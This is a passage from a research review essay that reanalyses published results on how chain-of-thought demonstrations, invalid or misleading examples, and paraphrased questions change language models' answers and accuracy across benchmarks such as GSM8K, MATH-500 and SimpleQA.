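| First step | 32 + 42 = 74 chocolates in total | 42 − 32 = 10 more for the sister than for Leah |
| Next steps | 74 − 35 = 39 | 10 + 35 = 45, then 45 − 6 = 39 |
| Answer | 39 | 39 |

The invalid version starts with an irrelevant difference and reaches 39 only by subtracting a 6 that appears nowhere in the problem.

On 800 GSM8K questions, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 15.4% when the demonstrations contained no reasoning, 48.5% when the reasoning was valid and 39.5% when it was invalid. Wang and colleagues report that invalid demonstrations keep over 80–90% of the performance, but this includes what the model could do without a chain of thought. The share of the gain that survives is

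(39.5 − 15.4) / (48.5 − 15.4) = 73%

The same calculation for the other models they tested gives:

| Model | No reasoning | Invalid reasoning | Valid reasoning | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4% | 39.5% | 48.5% | 73% |
| PaLM | 15.0% | 31.8% | 37.0% | 76% |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2% | 51.5% | 54.5% | 92% |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8% | 64.4% | 63.8% | 101% |

Google had already trained Flan-PaLM on arithmetic with chains of thought, so it had the least to learn from the demonstrations.

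Valid reasoning in the demonstrations still helped text-davinci-002. The model answered 134 questions correctly only with the valid demonstrations and 62 only with the invalid ones. McNemar's statistic for this difference is 72²/196, or 26.4, far above the 6.63 that Bao and colleagues required for significance. Wang and colleagues nevertheless treat the 62 as further evidence that validity and performance are only loosely connected. Switching between the two kinds of demonstration changed whether the model was right on almost a quarter of the questions, although the net difference was only 9 points.

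The model did not imitate the invalid method in the demonstrations. Its chains of thought looked like ordinary ones, and when its answer was right, the steps leading to it were almost always sound.

Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, repeated the test on all 23 BIG-Bench Hard tasks with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. One demonstration evaluates the expression "not ((not not True))". The valid chain reduces the inner part to True, then negates it to get False. The invalid chain reduces "not not True" to "not True" on the false ground that English does not permit multiple negatives. It then repeats the mistake, which cancels the first error and also gives False. Averaged over the tasks, invalid demonstrations did nearly as well as valid ones, and both beat demonstrations without reasoning.

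While writing these prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues found errors in the published demonstrations for three tasks, including one that gives −61 × −3 as 123, so researchers had been using invalid demonstrations without noticing. The invalid chain above still states the correct order of operations and simplifies the expression step by step, and a model could learn a good deal from it. Schaeffer and colleagues' description of the altered reasoning as "completely illogical" is therefore too strong.

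### What the invalid demonstrations still conveyed

When Wang, Min and colleagues next shuffled the numbers and the wording in each demonstration's chain of thought, text-davinci-002's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 23.1%. When they paired each question with reasoning about something else, accuracy fell to 11.0%, below the model's score without any reasoning. For instance, they followed the question about Leah's chocolates with a calculation of how many inches Patricia's hair still had to grow. Of 20 chains the model wrote after seeing these demonstrations, 15 were irrelevant to the questions it was answering.

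Part of that drop may come from the answers, because this change also replaced the correct 39 with 21. Accuracy fell only to 32.8% when the story was moved to Patricia's hair but kept Leah's numbers and the answer 39.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, found a result that at first seems to conflict with this. They gave Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 base models demonstrations from other tasks, such as judging sentences about sports, followed by a GSM8K question. The models still did the math, and with some of these prompts they scored almost as well as with math demonstrations. The models also picked up the demonstrations' style, using more connecting words such as "so" and "therefore" than when told only to think step by step.

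The difference may depend on whether each chain addresses its own question. A sports demonstration answers a sports question, so a model that imitates it will address whatever question comes next. In the demonstration about Patricia, the chain doesn't address the question above it, and text-davinci-002 imitated that too. If so, models took from the demonstrations the practice of working through the question at hand in order, rather than the subject or the particular method.

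### Newer models and plain instructions

Models that already have this practice should gain little from seeing it. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step and box the answer, so the tests measured what demonstrations add to that instruction.

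When Cheng and colleagues scored the boxed number in each GSM8K response, eight demonstrations usually did no better than the instruction alone, and often did worse. This held for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and most of the other recent models, with seven different methods of choosing the demonstrations. Demonstrations had seemed to help at first because the scoring software took the last number in a response as the answer, even if the model had boxed a different one, and demonstrations taught the models to end with the answer. With that software, even demonstrations that consisted mostly of "xxx" raised the score if they kept the phrase "So the answer is".

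Older and weaker models (Llama 2 7B, the first Qwen 7B and Llama 3.2 1B) still improved substantially with demonstrations after the correction. Cheng and colleagues suggest that these models lack reasoning patterns that newer ones learned in training. Higher-quality demonstrations, written by DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5-Max, generally beat the traditional ones but seldom beat the plain instruction.

Cheng and colleagues then replaced half of the tokens in the demonstrations with "XXX", shuffled all the words, or replaced every word. In most settings, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters hardly changed. The researchers conclude that strong models tend to ignore demonstrations, citing Qwen2.5-7B's low attention to them.

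The error counts reported by Cheng and colleagues suggest that at least one model does not ignore its demonstrations. Llama 3.1 8B made 183 errors on GSM8K without demonstrations and 182 with eight of them, but only 91 of these were on the same questions. The demonstrations therefore changed 183 of the 1,319 answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, for a net difference of one question. Cheng and colleagues call this an inherent bias of the experiment and consider average accuracy a valid measure of a prompt's effect. Average accuracy does measure whether demonstrations improve the score, but not whether the model ignores them. Shuffled demonstrations would show how many of the 183 changes come from the demonstrations' content and how many from any change to the prompt.

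### Four false demonstrations or forty

Cheng and colleagues never used more than eight demonstrations, and their noise contained no alternative rule that a model could learn. Yang and colleagues made demonstrations consistently false and raised their number to 40. They did this in two ways:

- **False answers:** the reasoning stays correct, but a wrong answer follows it.
- **False reasoning:** the answer stays correct, but the steps are wrong. In GSM8K, plus and minus signs change places, as do signs for multiplication and division.

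With four or five demonstrations, neither change made much difference. With 40, each change roughly halved accuracy on GSM8K and on Date Understanding, a set of questions about calendar dates. Wang, Min and colleagues found that invalid reasoning does modest damage, so their finding may hold only for short prompts.

False answers in the demonstrations lowered accuracy most sharply on the coin-flip task that Wei and colleagues introduced, because the only possible answers are yes and no, and a model can learn to swap them. An 8-billion-parameter model did so, although earlier work had suggested that only much larger models could learn to reverse labels. False reasoning hardly affected accuracy on this task. Yang and colleagues suggest that with only two possible answers, the model could still associate each one with a pattern in the question.

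Demonstrations with false reasoning should mainly change which chain the model writes, P(X | Z), while those with false answers should change how it gets from the chain to the answer, P(Y | X, Z). A model that swaps yes and no could write a correct chain and then give the opposite answer. On GSM8K, the false answers were random numbers, so the only rule to learn was that the answer need not follow from the steps. Forty such demonstrations might teach a model to disregard its chain, much as noisy training data taught the small transformer to skip its reasoning step. Testing this would require scoring the chains and answers separately, but Yang and colleagues report only the accuracy of the answers.

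### Correct demonstrations that lower accuracy

A demonstration can mislead a model even when its reasoning and answer are both right. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, altered the questions in demonstrations but kept each answer correct. In film reviews, they reversed the meaning and updated the label, so that "I can say ... that this film is wonderful" (positive) became "I can't say ... that this film is wonderful" (negative). In logic and math problems, they added irrelevant facts or numbers and left the reasoning and answer unchanged.

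Altering the reviews had the largest effect. The models saw 32 labeled examples and classified a new, unaltered review without writing a chain of thought. When all 32 examples were altered, Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 56.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 98.2% to 66.0%. The accuracy of the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models hardly changed. Qiu and colleagues also replaced examples with neutral statements such as "The sun rises in the east". This reduced accuracy only mildly, so confusion about the task alone doesn't explain the smaller models' large drops.

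These models seem to have learned a surface pattern. In the altered examples, a word like "wonderful" can appear in a review labeled negative. A model that overlooks the "can't" in such a review could learn to associate praise with a negative label and do the same with ordinary reviews. As with the reversed coin flips, the rule concerns the answer, and there are only two labels to swap.

The logic demonstrations included reasoning, and here the effects were smaller. The table shows accuracy on the hardest problems with eight demonstrations.

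| Model | No demonstrations | Original demonstrations | All eight altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0% | 57.8% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.3% | 75.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.5% | 74.5% | 67.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 82.0% | 87.1% | 86.6% |

All five models did worse with altered demonstrations than with the originals, but three of them still did better than with no demonstrations. With altered demonstrations, Llama 3.1 70B kept about two thirds of the gain it got from the originals. The two Qwen models also gained considerably from the original demonstrations, so Cheng and colleagues' conclusion about strong models, drawn from school and competition math, does not extend to every kind of reasoning. Even with the original demonstrations, Gemma 4 31B did slightly worse than with none.

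Qiu and colleagues also varied where the altered film reviews appeared. With 28 of the 32 examples altered, Llama 2 7B scored 58.1% when the altered ones came last, closest to the question, and 70.1% when they came first. They interpret this as sensitivity to the most recent examples. Position had the opposite effect on Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 92.8% with the altered examples last and 85.2% with them first.

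### Copying from similar problems

The usual advice for reasoning-trained models is to leave demonstrations out. DeepSeek found that demonstrations could impair R1 and evaluated it without them, and OpenAI's guidance for its reasoning models advises against chain-of-thought prompts. This may be because most published demonstrations are shorter and simpler than what these models write themselves.

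*From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation with long demonstrations written by R1. The demonstrations for each question were the most similar solved problems from a collection of 114,000. The tests covered three Qwen3 models and two distilled R1 models on GPQA Diamond and the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. Every model did worse with demonstrations than without them. On AIME, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, the losses were 1–5% with one demonstration and 4–8% with three.

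The researchers attribute part of this to copying. One AIME question is about eight-digit numbers that use the digits 1 to 8 and are divisible by 22. The retrieved problem uses the same digits to form two four-digit numbers that are as close together as possible, and its solution splits the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The model reused this idea and concluded that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions must each add up to 18.

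Wang, Liang and colleagues present this as a misapplied rule, but the conclusion is correct. The digits 1 to 8 add up to 36. A number is divisible by 11 only if its two sums of alternate digits differ by a multiple of 11. Here the difference must be even, because the total is even, and it can't exceed 16, because each sum is between 10 and 26. The difference must therefore be zero, so both sums are 18. At worst, the copied step distracted the model from the other requirement, an even last digit.

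A second case is more convincing. The task is to find ways to choose some of 16 chairs so that no chosen chair has chosen neighbors on both sides, which rules out three in a row. The retrieved problem ruled out adjacent pairs, and the model applied that stricter rule to the chairs. The researchers class this as a failure to transfer a useful strategy, though it looks just as much like copying from a similar problem.

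These cases show that copying happens, but not how much of the loss it explains. All the demonstrations were similar to their questions, so the main experiment doesn't compare similar with dissimilar ones. The demonstrations were also very long (the reasoning in an AIME demonstration averaged about 6,100 tokens), and text of that length might impair a model whatever it contained. Unrelated solutions of the same length would have been a useful control.

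In the proposed remedy, the model compares the demonstration problem with the new one, extracts useful ideas from the demonstration, and then solves the new problem without seeing the demonstration's solution. For a distilled 7-billion-parameter R1 model, this raised AIME accuracy from 42.0% without demonstrations to 48.0%. Sampling three ordinary answers and taking the most common one gave 46.7%, so most of the improvement may come from the extra computation rather than the demonstration.

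### Reasoning models that improved

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, reached the opposite conclusion. They compared a bare question, the same question with "Let's think step by step" added, and a prompt with five demonstrations. Across distilled R1 models and two community models, one or other addition improved accuracy in 72% of cases. The paper's abstract adds that a single demonstration consistently worked better than several. These are some of the results:

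| Distilled R1 model and benchmark | Bare question | "Let's think step by step" | Five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, MATH | 29.4% | 65.8% | 67.2% |
| 32B, MATH | 42.3% | 75.6% | 79.0% |
| 32B, AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 13.3% | 43.3% |
| 8B, AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 3.3% | 23.3% |

The first column explains much of the disagreement. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.7% on the bare AIME 2024 questions, whereas Wang, Liang and colleagues measured 42.0% for the same model on the 2025 exam. The exams are unlikely to differ enough to explain that gap. Many responses to the bare questions contained fewer than 30 tokens of thinking. At the other extreme, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 414 reflections such as "Wait" per AIME question, which suggests that it often got stuck in a loop. With five demonstrations, the average was below 3.

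The demonstrations thus seem to have corrected a setup in which the models were not reasoning normally. On MATH, five ordinary words produced most of the improvement. Demonstrations helped the 32-billion-parameter model more on AIME, but one year's exam has only 30 problems, so an increase from 10.0% to 43.3% means 10 more correct answers. Ge and colleagues provide good evidence that demonstrations can change the length and form of a reasoning model's chain of thought, but they don't show that such models generally need demonstrations.

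Yang and colleagues found the same kind of influence in models without special reasoning training. Replacing short demonstrations with long ones from a distilled R1 model increased the Llama 3.1 8B base model's average response length on GSM8K from 92 tokens to 343, and its accuracy from 26.8% to 46.2%. But still longer demonstrations from QwQ-32B reduced the instruction-tuned version's accuracy from 77.0% to 62.0%.

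### Through the chain or around it

Most of these studies changed the demonstrations and let the model write a new chain and a new answer, so their results combine two effects of the demonstrations on the answer, one direct and one through the chain. If Q is the question, D the demonstrations, X the chain and Y the answer, changing D can change both P(X | Q, D) and P(Y | X, Q, D).

Wang, Liang and colleagues separated the two factors by letting a model write its reasoning with a demonstration in the prompt, then removing the demonstration before the model answered. This replaces the second factor with P(Y | X, Q) and leaves the first unchanged. Removing the demonstration raised accuracy on both benchmarks for both models they tested, but accuracy stayed below its level without demonstrations. The demonstration had therefore harmed the answer both directly and through the reasoning. The direct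 harm may be small simply because long reasoning often already contains the answer.

*The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), one of the studies that Wang, Liang and colleagues cite, found that when a model has to infer a pattern from the demonstrations, it is less accurate if it writes a chain of thought than if it answers directly. For example, each demonstration might turn one list of numbers into another by an unstated rule. A model might continue the pattern correctly without being able to describe the rule. If it first writes down a wrong rule and then follows it, it can get a wrong answer where answering directly would have given the right one.

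Bao and colleagues tested whether demonstrations change how much an answer depends on its chain and on the rest of the instruction. With two demonstrations, the chain's average effect on GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 20.8 to 25.1 percentage points, while the instruction's average direct effect fell from 12.2 to 5.9 points. On these averages, demonstrations move the model closer to type I.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. Without demonstrations, Addition contributed about 0.085 of the instruction's average effect of 0.122, because rewordings and planted answers affected it so strongly. When Bao and colleagues added the two demonstrations, the instruction's effect rose on ProofWriter and FOLIO. The three remaining tasks had contributed only about 0.016 between them. So if the averages are comparable, most of the fall must have come from Addition. Adding more demonstrations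 did not bring steady improvement. The rise in the chain's effect is ambiguous, because demonstrations that make a model more accurate leave more right answers that a corrupted chain can turn wrong.

These figures also don't measure the influence of the demonstrations, because Bao and colleagues kept the demonstrations in place while they changed the wording or planted an answer. A fall in the instruction's effect means the model resisted those changes better, but it could still be copying from the demonstrations.

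How much a demonstration can change a model's output depends first on how good the model is at the task. A weak model relies on demonstrations for reasoning it can't produce alone, so both good and misleading ones affect it. A strong model's accuracy may barely change even when its chains or answers do, as with Llama 3.1 8B's 183 flips on GSM8K.

The number of demonstrations matters most when they all show the same pattern. A model can ignore a few false ones, but forty can outweigh what it learned in training. A repeated pattern can change the answer directly when there are only two possible answers, as with the swapped coin flips. Demonstrations have more room to affect the answer through the chain of thought when the task requires calculation, because they can change the chain's length, its order or the rule it applies.

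The evidence is weakest for similarity, although the chairs problem shows how it could do harm. The model can copy specific steps from a closely matching demonstration, but only a general approach from a demonstration of another task. To test the effect of similarity directly, an experimenter would give a model the same number of equally long demonstrations at several levels of similarity, then paste each resulting chain under the other sets of demonstrations and have the model answer again.

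## The same question in different words

Unlike demonstrations, rewording a question adds nothing to the prompt, so a model that understood both versions should answer them alike. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models and found that average accuracy changed little with the wording, but the answers to individual questions often changed.

### What counts as rewording

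Researchers have grouped several quite different changes under "prompt sensitivity":

- **Paraphrase:** the question keeps its meaning, so the answer should stay the same.
- **Format:** only the layout changes, such as the spacing, the capitals or the punctuation between fields.
- **An irrelevant clause:** the right answer stays the same, but the model has to recognize that the new information doesn't matter.
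- **A different instruction:** the prompt asks the model to reason in another way. A different chain of thought then shows that the model followed the instruction.

Some of the best-known results come from the second and third kinds. In 2023, Sclar, Choi and colleagues found that trivial formatting changes could shift the accuracy of Llama 2 13B by as much as 76 percentage points. A year later, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues) turned GSM8K problems into templates and changed the names and numbers. Accuracy varied noticeably between versions of the same problem. It fell by up to 65% when the researchers added a clause that seemed relevant but wasn't. In one problem, the clause said that five of the kiwis somebody picked were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five from the total.

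Both results are out of date because the models are old. Neither tests paraphrase, since new numbers change the calculation and an extra clause tests whether a model can ignore irrelevant information. The irrelevant facts added to MATH-500 tested the same ability in models before and after RLVR.

### How to check a paraphrase

Faghih and colleagues used two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA (short questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), and two math benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500. They had GPT-4.1-mini reword each question, sometimes giving it a tip about structure, such as reordering the clauses, and sometimes asking for a particular tone, such as formal or casual. They discarded any version that shared 80% or more of its words with the original.

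GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether both versions asked for exactly the same thing, and a smaller classifier tested whether each implied the other. On GSM8K, an average of 8.4 paraphrases per question passed both checks. The models answered with deterministic decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so random sampling should not have caused the differences.

An invented question with five wordings shows how the scoring works. A ferry leaves at 14:40 and the crossing takes 95 minutes, so it arrives at 16:15.

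| Wording | Model's answer | Right? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16:15 | Yes |
| Clauses reordered | 16:15 | Yes |
| Formal | 16:35 | No |
| Casual | 16:35 | No |
| Passive voice | 16:35 | No |

An ordinary benchmark would use only the original and score the model as right. Its average accuracy over the five wordings is 2/5, or 40%. The other measures each give a yes or no for the question:

- **Mismatch:** yes, because the original answer is right and the majority answer is wrong.
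- **Conflicting set:** yes, because the five answers don't all get the same label.
- **Right on some wording:** yes.
- **Right on every wording:** no.

Over a whole benchmark, each measure is a percentage of the questions. Faghih and colleagues call the difference between the last two percentages the reliability gap. A set can conflict without a mismatch. For example, if only the casual version had failed, the majority would still have agreed with the original.

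### Small changes on average, many changes underneath

Average accuracy over the wordings was usually within 5 points of accuracy on the originals, and never differed by more than 7.3. But the mismatch rate reached 23%, and up to 47% of the sets contained conflicting answers.

The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had the highest mismatch rate, which occurred on MATH-500. The published rates imply that of 129 questions, 18 went from right on the original to wrong by majority, and 12 went the other way. The number of correct answers therefore fell by only 6, although 30 questions had changed between right and wrong. Changes in opposite directions cancelled out, as in the test of GPT-4 on Multiplication.

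On the factual benchmarks, Faghih and colleagues labelled each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a mismatch can be a switch between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer. Qwen3-1.7B got only 1.1% of the original SimpleQA questions right but had a mismatch rate of 21.8%, so nearly all its mismatches must have been switches of this kind. On TruthfulQA, the same model had a mismatch rate of 23.1% with no change in accuracy, and about half of those mismatches were such switches.

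GPT-4.1 was among the steadier models:

| Benchmark | Right on the original | Average over wordings | Right by majority | Right on every wording | Mismatch | Conflicting sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 38.4% | 25.0% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 75.1% | 58.5% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 93.6% | 70.0% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 90.9% | 84.6% | 4.9% | 7.7% |

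On SimpleQA, the model's majority answer was correct for one more of the 1,040 questions when they were reworded. It lost about 45 right answers and gained about 46.

Some of the figures for conflicting sets can't be correct as defined. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 answered 94.0% of the original questions correctly, but only 70.0% correctly in every wording. At least 24% of the sets must therefore contain both right and wrong answers, but the reported figure is 15.1%. More detailed rates in the paper's appendix imply about 26.5%. For the small Qwen3 model behind the 47% maximum, they imply about 65%, so that maximum is probably too low.

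Some models answered an additional 30% of questions correctly on at least one wording. Faghih and colleagues interpret this as knowledge that the models have but can't always retrieve. They argue that a lucky guess is unlikely when the answer could be any city or any number. That is true of a blind guess, but a model that has narrowed the answer to two plausible cities will probably name the right one at least once in nine attempts, which is weak evidence that it knew the answer.

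### A new chain for every wording

The model wrote a new response to each paraphrase, so the study measures the wording's total effect on the answer, both direct and through the chain of thought.

The models were mostly not reasoning at length. The GPT models in the main comparison are not reasoning-trained, and Qwen3 was run with long reasoning switched off. But they must have written out some steps on the math problems, because GPT-3.5 got 80.6% of the GSM8K questions right, whereas Bao and colleagues measured 30.0% when it answered without a chain of thought.

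Results for GPT-3.5 also allow a rough comparison of the total and direct effects of wording. When Bao and colleagues reworded the instruction on GSM8K and kept the chain fixed, they detected no change in the model's accuracy. When the model wrote a new chain for each wording of a problem, its mismatch rate was 12.7%, and it answered only 43.4% of the questions correctly in every wording. This suggests that wording affects answers to word problems mainly by changing the steps that the model writes. The comparison is rough because Bao and colleagues reworded the instruction, not the problem, and their test could not detect changes from right to wrong that were offset by changes from wrong to right. Pasting the chain from one paraphrase of a problem under another would settle this.

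Faghih and colleagues also ran the Qwen3 models with long reasoning switched on. These are the results for the largest, with 32 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Mismatch, reasoning off | Mismatch, reasoning on | Right on every wording, off | Right on every wording, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 15.0% | 20.5% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 13.7% | 9.5% | 44.1% | 69.8% |
| GSM8K | 4.1% | 3.1% | 67.9% | 71.1% |
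| MATH-500 | 6.2% | 2.1% | 76.7% | 93.6% |

Faghih and colleagues report that reasoning made answers more consistent on average across the benchmarks. On SimpleQA, however, it raised the mismatch rate in four of the six Qwen3 models. A model can recover from awkward wording by working through a math problem, but it can't work out an obscure date or name that it doesn't remember. A longer chain may then only give it more chances to switch to a different guess. The two runs also covered somewhat different sets of questions (1,024 and 840 for this model on SimpleQA), so small differences mean little.

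### Paraphrases that drift and graders that err

If a paraphrase changes the meaning of a question, a model that answers the paraphrase correctly will be marked wrong. Five people checked about 1,250 question pairs for Faghih and colleagues. They agreed with the automatic checks on 98.0% of the TruthfulQA pairs but only 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs.

That error rate lowers an average score only slightly, but it has a much larger effect when a single wrong answer fails the whole question. Suppose 5% of paraphrases, at random, changed the correct answer. A perfect model would score 95% on average, but with eight paraphrases per question it would get every wording right on only 0.95⁸, or 66%, of questions. GPT-4.1's 70.0% on GSM8K is therefore weak evidence that it is unreliable.

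The pattern across models also looks like drift. Each of the 13 models scored lower on the average GSM8K wording than on the original, and the strong ones all scored about 90% (89.7% for GPT-4.1, 89.2% for GPT-4o and 90.5% for Qwen3-32B with long reasoning). Faulty paraphrases would produce such a ceiling because every model faces them. Memorized benchmark questions could also explain why the originals are easier. Faghih and colleagues object that memorization can't account for the many questions that went from wrong to right, but memorization could be occurring alongside whatever caused those changes.

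To test for drift, they repeated the GSM8K analysis and kept only the paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted, an average of 7.3 per question. They concluded that the findings held. For weaker models, they did:

| Model | Mismatch, original checks | Mismatch, GPT-5 added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 12.7% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.7% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4o | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.7% | 1.4% |

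For the three stronger GPT models, a quarter to a half of the mismatches disappeared. A different second judge, GPT-5.4-mini, rejected almost half of the paraphrases, so even language models' judgments of whether two questions mean the same thing differ widely.

Grading errors accumulate in a similar way. If a grader mislabels 2% of answers at random, the chance of at least one wrong label among nine is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. A perfectly consistent model would then seem to contradict itself on about a sixth of the questions. For the factual benchmarks, Faghih and colleagues used four language models as graders and accepted a label only if at least three agreed, including both OpenAI models. This should remove many errors, though one of the graders, GPT-3.5, was also one of the models being tested.

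The mismatch rate is the safer measure because a single bad paraphrase or label seldom changes the majority, but it still depends heavily on the one answer to the original wording. By this measure, instability on math is real in small models, while most of the remaining instability in strong models could be measurement error. Drift is a less likely explanation on SimpleQA, where the human checkers agreed with 96.9% of the pairs and GPT-4.1's mismatch rate was still 13.9%.

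### Asking for a different approach

Paraphrasing a question may change the details of a chain of thought without changing the method. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) compared paraphrases with requests for another method by examining the internals of eight open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

The researchers wrote two paraphrases of each of 50 math problems, along with several prompts in which they asked for different valid approaches, such as checking the possible cases or isolating one unknown. The model wrote a solution, and the researchers ran the same text through it again. They recorded how strongly each part of the network responded to the reasoning tokens and how much that part mattered for predicting them. An algorithm then sorted these records into between 5 and 12 clusters without information about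 the topic or the prompt.

In an earlier test of such clusters, two language models classified 77–82% of them as containing solutions with a common approach, compared with 6–11% of random groups. A cluster is therefore a reasonable but rough sign of the method a model used.

Requests for different approaches produced at least two clusters on 60–96% of the problems, depending on the model. In seven of the eight models, 70–84% of the paraphrases stayed in the same cluster as the original wording, compared with only 48% in Mistral-7B.

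These two measures can't be compared directly, because a problem counts as shifted if any two of its approach prompts land in different clusters, whereas each paraphrase counts separately. For Qwen2.5-14B, 78% of paraphrases stayed in the same cluster, and approach prompts shifted 60% of problems. If the two paraphrases of each problem moved independently, at least one would have moved in 1 − 0.78², or 39%, of problems. The fairer comparison is therefore 60% with 39%. Requests for another approach still had more effect, but paraphrasing also had a considerable effect.

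Goudarzi and colleagues measured internal activity but not whether the answers changed. If their result also holds for questions whose answers flip when the question is reworded, many of those flips come from mistakes in applying the same method, such as misreading a quantity, and fewer come from switching methods.

"Think step by step" is the most familiar request to reason differently. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested it in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025) by asking each question many times. In models without special reasoning training, it generally raised average accuracy a little, but also made answers more variable and caused some errors on questions the models otherwise got right. Many recent models reasoned in steps without being told to, and the request made little difference to them. Reasoning-trained models gained little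 or nothing and took longer to answer with the request. The phrase changes much less than it did when models answered directly by default.

### Newer models

Two studies of more recent models found little effect of paraphrase, though neither is as detailed as that of Faghih and colleagues.

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, included ten moral scenarios in two wordings each. These are the numbers of pairs on which each model gave the same yes-or-no verdict:

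| Model | Reasoning off or minimal | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 | 10 |

Reasoning did not make verdicts more consistent here, but there was hardly any room for improvement. With only ten pairs, a model that agreed with itself just 75% of the time would still match on 9 or 10 of them in about a quarter of such tests. All five models also gave the same verdict without reasoning on 79 of Madur's 100 scenarios, so many of the scenarios were probably so clear that no rewording would change the verdict.

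In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models what to rescue first in minor accidents. In one accident, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimeters of water when an e-book reader falls in beside it. Models often chose to move the dog, which was in no danger. To check that this did not depend on the wording, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite the 285 prompts and kept the 262 rewrites that two other models accepted.

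| Model | Chose the person or animal, original | Chose the person or animal, paraphrase | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −6.3 to +0.3 points |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | −4.8 to +9.1 points |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −5.6 to +3.8 points |

None of these changes is reliably different from zero. The intervals are too wide to rule out a shift of several points, and they don't measure how many individual choices flipped. When each prompt was run four times with identical wording, DeepSeek V4 Pro made both choices at least once on 35% of the prompts. These runs used random sampling, so a paraphrase would have to produce more variation than this before anyone could attribute the difference to the wording.

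Li and colleagues also reworded sentences inside the chain of thought. When a Qwen3.5 model had written that living beings come before property, replacing that claim with a neutral sentence made the model choose the person or animal 10–15 points less often. Paraphrasing the claim did not produce the same drop. The sentence's content therefore mattered more than its phrasing, which agrees with Lanham and colleagues' finding that accuracy hardly changed when another model reworded the chain.

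Paraphrasing alone sometimes changed the answers, however. In a related test, a model called dots3-note-prev first stated correctly that the object was at greater risk, then chose the object 97.1% of the time. This rate fell to 91.4% after a paraphrase of the model's statement and to 81.5% after a version with the conclusion removed. Because rewording alone lowered the rate by nearly 6 points, the researchers needed the paraphrase as a control to avoid attributing the whole 15.6-point drop to the missing conclusion.

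### Identical runs, different lists

*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) tested whether a user who gets the same answer ten times can conclude that the model is sure of it. The study used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model received a table of 127 genes, each with borderline statistical evidence that its activity differed between two kinds of tissue sample. The model had to choose the 20 genes most likely to be real findings.

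With a given prompt, ten runs produced nearly identical lists. Riasat then compared two prompts that she describes as semantically equivalent, using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of genes on both lists by the number on either. If two lists of 20 share *s* genes, the index is

*s* / (40 − *s*)

It was 0.74 for GPT-5.2, 0.08 for Gemini and 1.00 for Claude, which correspond to 17, 3 and 20 shared genes.

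Gemini returned very different lists for two prompts that asked for different rankings, as Riasat partly concedes. The first prompt told the model to use both the size of the effect and the statistical evidence. The second told it to rank mainly by size and to use the evidence only to break ties. A model that followed both prompts should return different lists. On an earlier prompt with the same task as the first, Gemini's list exactly matched a ranking by statistical evidence. If Gemini made a mistake, it may have been to neglect effect size before the prompt stressed it.

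Claude's perfect agreement is no more reassuring, because a model that doesn't use its input can still give the same answer across runs and wordings. In another ranking task on the same data, none of the 20 genes Claude returned in each run were in the table.

The case is therefore weak evidence about paraphrase, but it does show that repeating a prompt can't reveal how much the answer depends on it. Riasat's materials allow a better test. Two of her prompts describe the ranking task in the same words and differ only in their rules about output, such as a reminder to list exactly 20 genes. Comparing the lists from those two prompts would show whether a change that is irrelevant to the ranking still affects the ranking.

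### Voting over several wordings

If answers vary with the wording, one remedy is to ask in several ways and take the most common answer. Voting amplifies the model's tendency to be right or wrong. With five wordings and independent answers, a model that is right 60% of the time on each wording gives a correct majority 68% of the time, while one that is right 40% of the time does so only 32% of the time.

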